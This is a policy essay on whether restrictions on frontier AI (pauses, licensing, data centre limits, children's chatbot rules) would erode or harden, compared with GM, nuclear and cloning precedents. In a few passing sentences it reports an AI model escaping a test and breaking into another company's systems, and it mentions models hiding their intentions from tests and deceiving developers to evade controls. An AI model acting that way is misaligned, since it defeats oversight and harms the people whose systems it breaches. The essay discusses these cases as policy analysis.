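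Jeffrey Heninger was more optimistic about holding a technology back. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he pointed out that nobody in the United States began building a new nuclear plant between 1978 and 2013, and that the rest of the economy kept growing. He argued that most invention in an industry happens in one or a few places, and that when regulation breaks up such a cluster, the work usually doesn't move elsewhere. Copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one, so a law can prevent an invention more easily than it can stop it from spreading. Nuclear power, his main example, is weaker evidence than he suggested, because high costs and slow growth in electricity demand also stopped American utilities from building plants. He acknowledged that most of his evidence was for pauses of about 50 years.

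Matthew Barnett worried that a pause on AI would last too long. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He expected a government to pause AI until somebody proved it safe, which nobody knows how to do, because a system that hides its intentions might pass every test. Chips would improve during the pause, so companies could make a sudden leap once it ended, and that prospect would make governments more reluctant to end it. As training became cheaper, more people would be able to break the rules, and Barnett thought that only something like a global police state could enforce them for decades.

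### What has changed since 2023

Campaigners for a pause now have political allies, but not enough to pass a law. The bill from Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI, and Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Some technology executives have also urged the United Nations to act, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, whereas Monsanto's executives never did anything similar. Yet none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

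Trigger events have happened too, but they have changed officials' minds more than voters'. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that until then the White House had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security. In July, legislators introduced a bill for an AI "kill switch" days after an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into another company's systems, according to the newsletter The Framework (2026). Polls on AI hardly moved, whereas European support for GM food fell steeply before ministers acted. Officials who change their minds because of one event can change them back because of another, and are more likely to if voters have not moved with them.

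The same incidents weaken one of Barnett's premises. He wrote that the case for an AI catastrophe was abstract and did not rest on the behaviour of real systems, and he noted that the best model at the time behaved well. An escape from a test is evidence about a real system, though it does not show that a catastrophe is near.

Two other premises now look doubtful. Harrison thought the AI lobby of 2023 was probably no bigger than the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s, which spent over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. But in August 2025 a single campaign group backed by AI investors, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million. Heninger's argument works best when one country does most of the inventing, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American ones on several tests.

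### How AI compares with the earlier cases

| | GM crops in Europe | Nuclear power | Cloned babies | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Mostly relaxed about safety | Mostly in favour | Mostly opposed | Divided |
| Benefits already in daily use | Few | Large in Sweden and Germany, none in Austria | None | Large for today's models, none for future ones |
| International rivalry | Trade disputes | Little | Little | Strong |
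| Can people import or copy it? | Yes, as animal feed | Yes, as electricity | Only by travelling abroad | Very easily once a model is public |
| Money behind it | A few seed companies, with food companies divided | Utilities, often unsure of the profits | Almost none | Some of the world's richest companies |
| Shocks | BSE | Reactor accidents, then a gas crisis | None that changed opinion | Escapes and break-ins so far |

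Of the differences between AI and the earlier cases, expert opinion is the most favourable to lasting restrictions. A government that restricted frontier AI could find eminent scientists to defend the decision, though its opponents would find some too. European governments mostly could not find such scientists to defend their GM bans.

A law that took away today's chatbots would deprive people of a daily benefit, as Germany's phase-out did, while a law against training more powerful models would block something nobody has used yet, as Austria's ban did. Voters would probably not miss those models, but companies and governments would, because they can foresee what the models might do for them.

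Rivalry with China has no real parallel in the disputes over GM food or cloning. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a Trump administration determined to remove whatever it sees as an obstacle to winning the AI race. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Rivalry doesn't always prevent restraint. Sweden had the means to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but gave up the programme in 1968. Harrison gives public protest a small share of the credit, but Sweden also concluded that a few bombs would protect it little and might draw it into a war. Few leaders now think the same of advanced AI.

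The European restrictions on GM crops lasted partly because farmers could import feed instead of growing it. Access to foreign AI models can also make an AI law easier to live with but less effective. When Italy's data protection authority got ChatGPT blocked in the spring of 2023, demand for software that disguises a user's location jumped. The block ended after four weeks, once OpenAI had changed its privacy information and age checks. A country that stopped its own companies from training new models would probably still let people use foreign ones, in which case it would give up the industry without avoiding much of the risk.

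A future shock could push public opinion on AI either way. An attack that AI made possible might turn people against it, as Chernobyl turned them against nuclear reactors. Mass layoffs might do the same, and might affect more people directly. A Chinese lead in AI, or a cure from an AI laboratory, could increase support for AI, as the 2022 gas crisis did for nuclear power.

### A pause on training frontier models

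A pause on AI training resembles the 1999 halt on GM approvals in its legal design. Ministers intended that halt to last only until the EU had new rules, and the Sanders–Casar bill would likewise pause advanced AI until a new federal department had issued safety rules.

The best precedent for a pause between rivals is the halt in nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped in November 1958, without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union, which had prepared in secret, began a series of dozens of tests, and the Americans resumed their own within weeks. Eight weeks after it ended the pause, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Nobody has exploded a larger one since, which Heninger takes as a sign that later test bans worked. The treaty that the three governments signed in 1963 has lasted much better than the pause did. It banned only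 tests that other countries could detect fairly easily and left underground testing legal.

Campaign groups and many AI researchers would defend a pause, and so might workers who fear for their jobs. Companies might too, if it bound their competitors. But no group would profit from a pause as reliably as organic farmers profit from the GM rules, so it would depend heavily on people continuing to fear AI.

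A pause would most likely end after a credible report that China was about to overtake the United States. Even if voters still supported the pause, an American president who believed the report could decline to enforce the law or press Congress to repeal it. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, already object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, so the bill would also instruct the government to seek agreements with other countries.

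Barnett's argument about chips is most convincing as a warning against ending a pause suddenly. Companies would have better hardware and several years of untested ideas, and each would fear that the others had started first. Regulators would face a larger jump in AI ability than any they had seen. If nobody had used the pause to develop better tests, most of its benefit would be lost within months. Lifting the pause in stages, with a limit on computing power that rises each year, would reduce the jump.

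### Licensing with tests before release

Licensing for AI has precedents in the EU's system for GM crops and the American system for nuclear plants. Both frighten the AI industry because few new products got through either. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post summing up the 2023 debate, exaggerated when it joked that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had met its goal of preventing major accidents by preventing any plants from being built between 1975 and 2023. Dozens of reactors with earlier permits opened after 1975, one of them in 2016, and the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979.

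A licensing system can become a ban without anyone voting for one if nothing is allowed until officials approve it. Under the EU's GM rules, farmers could not grow a crop until it was approved, so deadlock had the effect of a ban. American drug law has a different rule for human trials, which a company may begin 30 days after it applies unless the regulator objects. Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill in Congress, would require approval before release, so a regulator without enough staff could hold up every new model. If the law only gave the regulator power to block dangerous models, the same staff shortage would let every model through.

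The regulator's staff and the companies that sell tests and audits would defend a licensing law. This group is already forming. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Large developers might also come to support the law, because they could afford to comply and smaller rivals might not. Bernauer found that European food companies ended up supporting strict GM rules, though mainly to protect their brands.

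Hashim and colleagues also say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. No act of Congress requires pre-release approval today, so a president could drop it as easily as Obama ended Bush's limits on stem cell funding, which took one signature. A statute would be harder to undo, though a president who disliked it could still appoint a regulator who approved everything.

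If licensing ended overnight, companies could release the models the regulator had refused, which are the ones with the most worrying test results. Hospitals, banks and other customers that had treated a licence as a sign of safety would need time to build their own checks, so a repeal that kept the duty to publish test results would do much less damage.

### Local limits on data centres

Ireland has already tried restricting data centres and stopped. They use almost a quarter of the country's electricity, up from about 5% a decade earlier. In 2021 the energy regulator, worried about blackouts, told grid operators to connect new ones only if they met strict criteria. According to *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, a note by the Irish law firm William Fry, the regulator thought a moratorium inappropriate, but its criteria worked as one around Dublin. Under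 the rules that replaced it in December 2025, a new data centre must have generators or batteries that can meet its full demand, supply power to the grid when needed, and match at least 80% of its yearly use with new renewable energy (Duggan, 2025, *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers*).

Engineers' warnings about the grid drove the Irish halt, whereas voters are driving the American restrictions. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres and chose to limit data centres in 40. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a review by a lobbying firm, notes that in a September count, citizens' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot. Most of the votes therefore took place where opponents were already organised, which makes the result less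 representative than it looks. Ten of the 50 measures planned for the year were only advisory. In Ohio, a proposal for a statewide ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts did not get enough signatures to reach the ballot.

New York went further in July 2026, when its governor halted new data centres above 50 megawatts for up to a year. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) counts 14 state legislatures that have considered restrictions.

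Of the four measures, local limits have the most dependable defenders, because neighbours vote in small elections and can recall their councillors. In Andover, New Jersey, the township committee planned to rezone land for a data centre, but faced furious opposition from residents and banned data centres instead. *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026) reports that the mayor decided no amount of money was worth dividing the town.

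Courts and state governments are the main threat to AI restrictions driven by the public. Voters in Trenton, Ohio, banned data centres above 25 megawatts by about four to one, and nine days later the developer Prologis sued. Prologis argues that the city had already approved its 250-megawatt project and that it has spent more than $42 million. Another developer says that a ban in Monroe Township, New Jersey, violates its right to free speech, and the privacy group EPIC has joined others in defending the ban. Logan County, Illinois, lost its twelve-month moratorium within about two months, when the county's chief prosecutor declared it invalid (Olsen 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*). But a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a moratorium, though the developer may try again (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*).

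Ending a local limit would hardly affect the risks of frontier AI, since companies can build elsewhere, but the town would lose its bargaining power over noise, water and electricity bills. If a whole state lifted its limit at once, its grid would face a rush of applications. New York already had more than 12 gigawatts of large projects waiting to connect. Ireland avoided much of this rush by replacing its halt with demanding conditions.

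### Rules on children's chatbots

Of the older cases, bans on cloning babies are the most similar to rules on children's chatbots, because almost nobody campaigns against either. But children already use chatbots, and companies earn money from them, so the American law on children's online privacy is a closer match. It requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. The law has been in force since 2000, and the Federal Trade Commission has strengthened its rules twice. It has lasted partly because it requires little of companies that say they have no users under 13, and children can easily lie about their age.

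California already has a law on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Since January 2026 it has required companies to maintain a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Parents' groups, paediatricians and state attorneys general would defend rules like these, and politicians from both parties would find it embarrassing to repeal them.

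Courts have struck down several American laws of this kind. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down most of a law against indecent material that children might see online, and in 2011 it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court has since become more willing to allow such restrictions, and in June 2025 it let Texas require age checks on pornographic sites. Nobody yet knows how far the right to free speech covers what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case brought by the mother of a boy who had killed himself, declined for the time being to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech.

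Rules to protect children could fail in Congress as the cloning ban did. Nearly everyone wanted that ban, but it failed because each side tied it to the dispute over research cloning. A House subcommittee approved over a dozen bills on online harms to children in December 2025, but the broader ones divided the parties over whether federal law should override state law, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A weak national rule could replace stronger state ones, as happened with Vermont's GM labels. That risk has receded somewhat for frontier AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years, but none of the three main frontier bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

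If a rule protecting children from AI suddenly lapsed, companies would still have some reason to keep its safeguards, because parents could sue them over a child's death. Character.AI, a leading AI companion service, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, after such lawsuits and before any law required it. Smaller services with little money to lose in court would drop their safeguards first, and parents might not notice.

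### Do restrictions erode or harden?

Five of the ten restrictions compared earlier are still in force, and of the others, only Bush's stem cell limits and Vermont's label lasted less than ten years, so neither pessimistic reading describes most of the record. Rules on facial recognition weakened faster, and the EU postponed part of its AI Act before it applied. In most of these quick reversals, a powerful party such as police forces, food companies or a new president wanted the restriction lifted.

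Barnett's fear that a temporary restriction would become permanent is better supported, though less than he suggested. He cited Germany, where a three-month suspension in March 2011 became a permanent phase-out. But a phase-out had been German law from 2002 until a few months before the Fukushima accident, so the government was largely returning to an earlier policy. California's law on new reactors is a stronger example, because nobody has met its waste condition in fifty years. A pause that lasts "until AI is proven safe" could last as long, because its condition might also go unmet.

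Many halts have instead ended when a regulator replaced them with permanent conditions. In 1974 scientists stopped some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and from 1976 American funding rules allowed them under safeguards. In 2014 the American government stopped funding certain research that could make viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it resumed funding with a new review process. The EU's halt on GM approvals and Ireland's on data centres ended the same way. These examples are not a random sample, but they suggest that a halt is often the first stage of a licensing system. The conditions determine how much goes ahead, and the outcomes range from a flourishing biotechnology industry in America to almost no GM crops in Europe.

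Limits on AI tools that people, police or armies already use seem more at risk of eroding than of hardening. Limits on AI that doesn't exist yet seem more at risk of hardening, provided that other countries also refrain from building it. If they don't, a pause would probably erode.

### Why the analogies may mislead

GM maize and nuclear reactors changed slowly while governments argued about them. Swedish voters in 1980 and Swedish legislators in 2010 were deciding about much the same reactors. AI changes within months, so the benefits people give up under a restriction would keep growing, and evading the restriction would probably keep getting easier. The balance of interests might be completely different two years after a law passed, and none of the earlier cases shows what happens to a restriction in that situation.

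Heninger answers that the few companies able to make the most advanced chips are easy to find, and that research would slow once money and talent left the field. This is plausible if every leading country joined a pause. If only some joined, money and talent could move to the others.

Suleyman's objection about general-purpose technologies is weaker, because a government can license frontier models without restricting the thousands of ordinary uses of AI. The objection about the speed of change is harder to answer. It suggests that the older cases are mainly useful for learning about politics, such as who organises, who can block a repeal and what courts will accept. Those cases are a poor guide to how long any particular limit on AI would work.

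### What to put in the law

The cases most clearly support tying the end of a restriction to a condition that somebody can meet. The EU's halt on GM approvals ended when legislators passed the rules that ministers had demanded, and Ireland's ended when the regulator published its policy. California's condition depends on a federal government that has little reason to help. Even a modest condition can fail if nobody has to act on it. For example, American funding for research on human fertilisation stopped for 13 years because there was no review board. A pause that depends on rules from a new department should therefore include a provision for what happens if the department misses its deadline. The evidence is only a handful of cases, but the mechanism is easy to follow in each.

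The evidence for expiry dates is mixed. California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras lapsed, but Congress always renews the Dickey Amendment on embryo research, which expires every year, because it is part of a budget that has to pass. An expiry date means that a law's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to win a vote. In a legislature as easy to block as the American Congress, that usually favours the opponents. A compulsory review that leaves the law in force avoids this, but there is little evidence on whether such reviews lead to changes.

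There is moderately good evidence that narrowly defined restrictions hold up better. Many countries easily banned cloning babies, while attempts to ban all cloning stalled in the US Senate and at the United Nations. The EU's court interpreted its broad definition of a GM organism to cover gene-edited plants, which many Europeans minded less than other GM plants, and it took eight years to pass a new law. But a narrow definition can miss the danger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared a federal draft with the laws in California and New York. The draft leaves out developers with revenue below $50 million, and its list of critical incidents omits cases where a model deceives its developers to escape their controls. Limits based on computing power also become outdated quickly, so a law should let a regulator update them.

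The case that expert backing helps restrictions last is the weakest of these. Only the bans on cloned babies clearly had it, and the nuclear bans in Austria and California have lasted about half a century without it. Expert backing may matter more for AI, because courts will ask for evidence and companies can hire their own scientists. Researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, so legislators are more likely to get expert backing for independent testing than for a permanent ban.

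Whether a restriction holds may depend as much on its timing as on its wording. Limits that came before people relied on a technology, such as Austria's, have cost little to keep, whereas Germany had to compensate the owners of working reactors. Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, adopted stricter rules in October 2026, but planners still approved a data centre that November because the developers had applied before the change.
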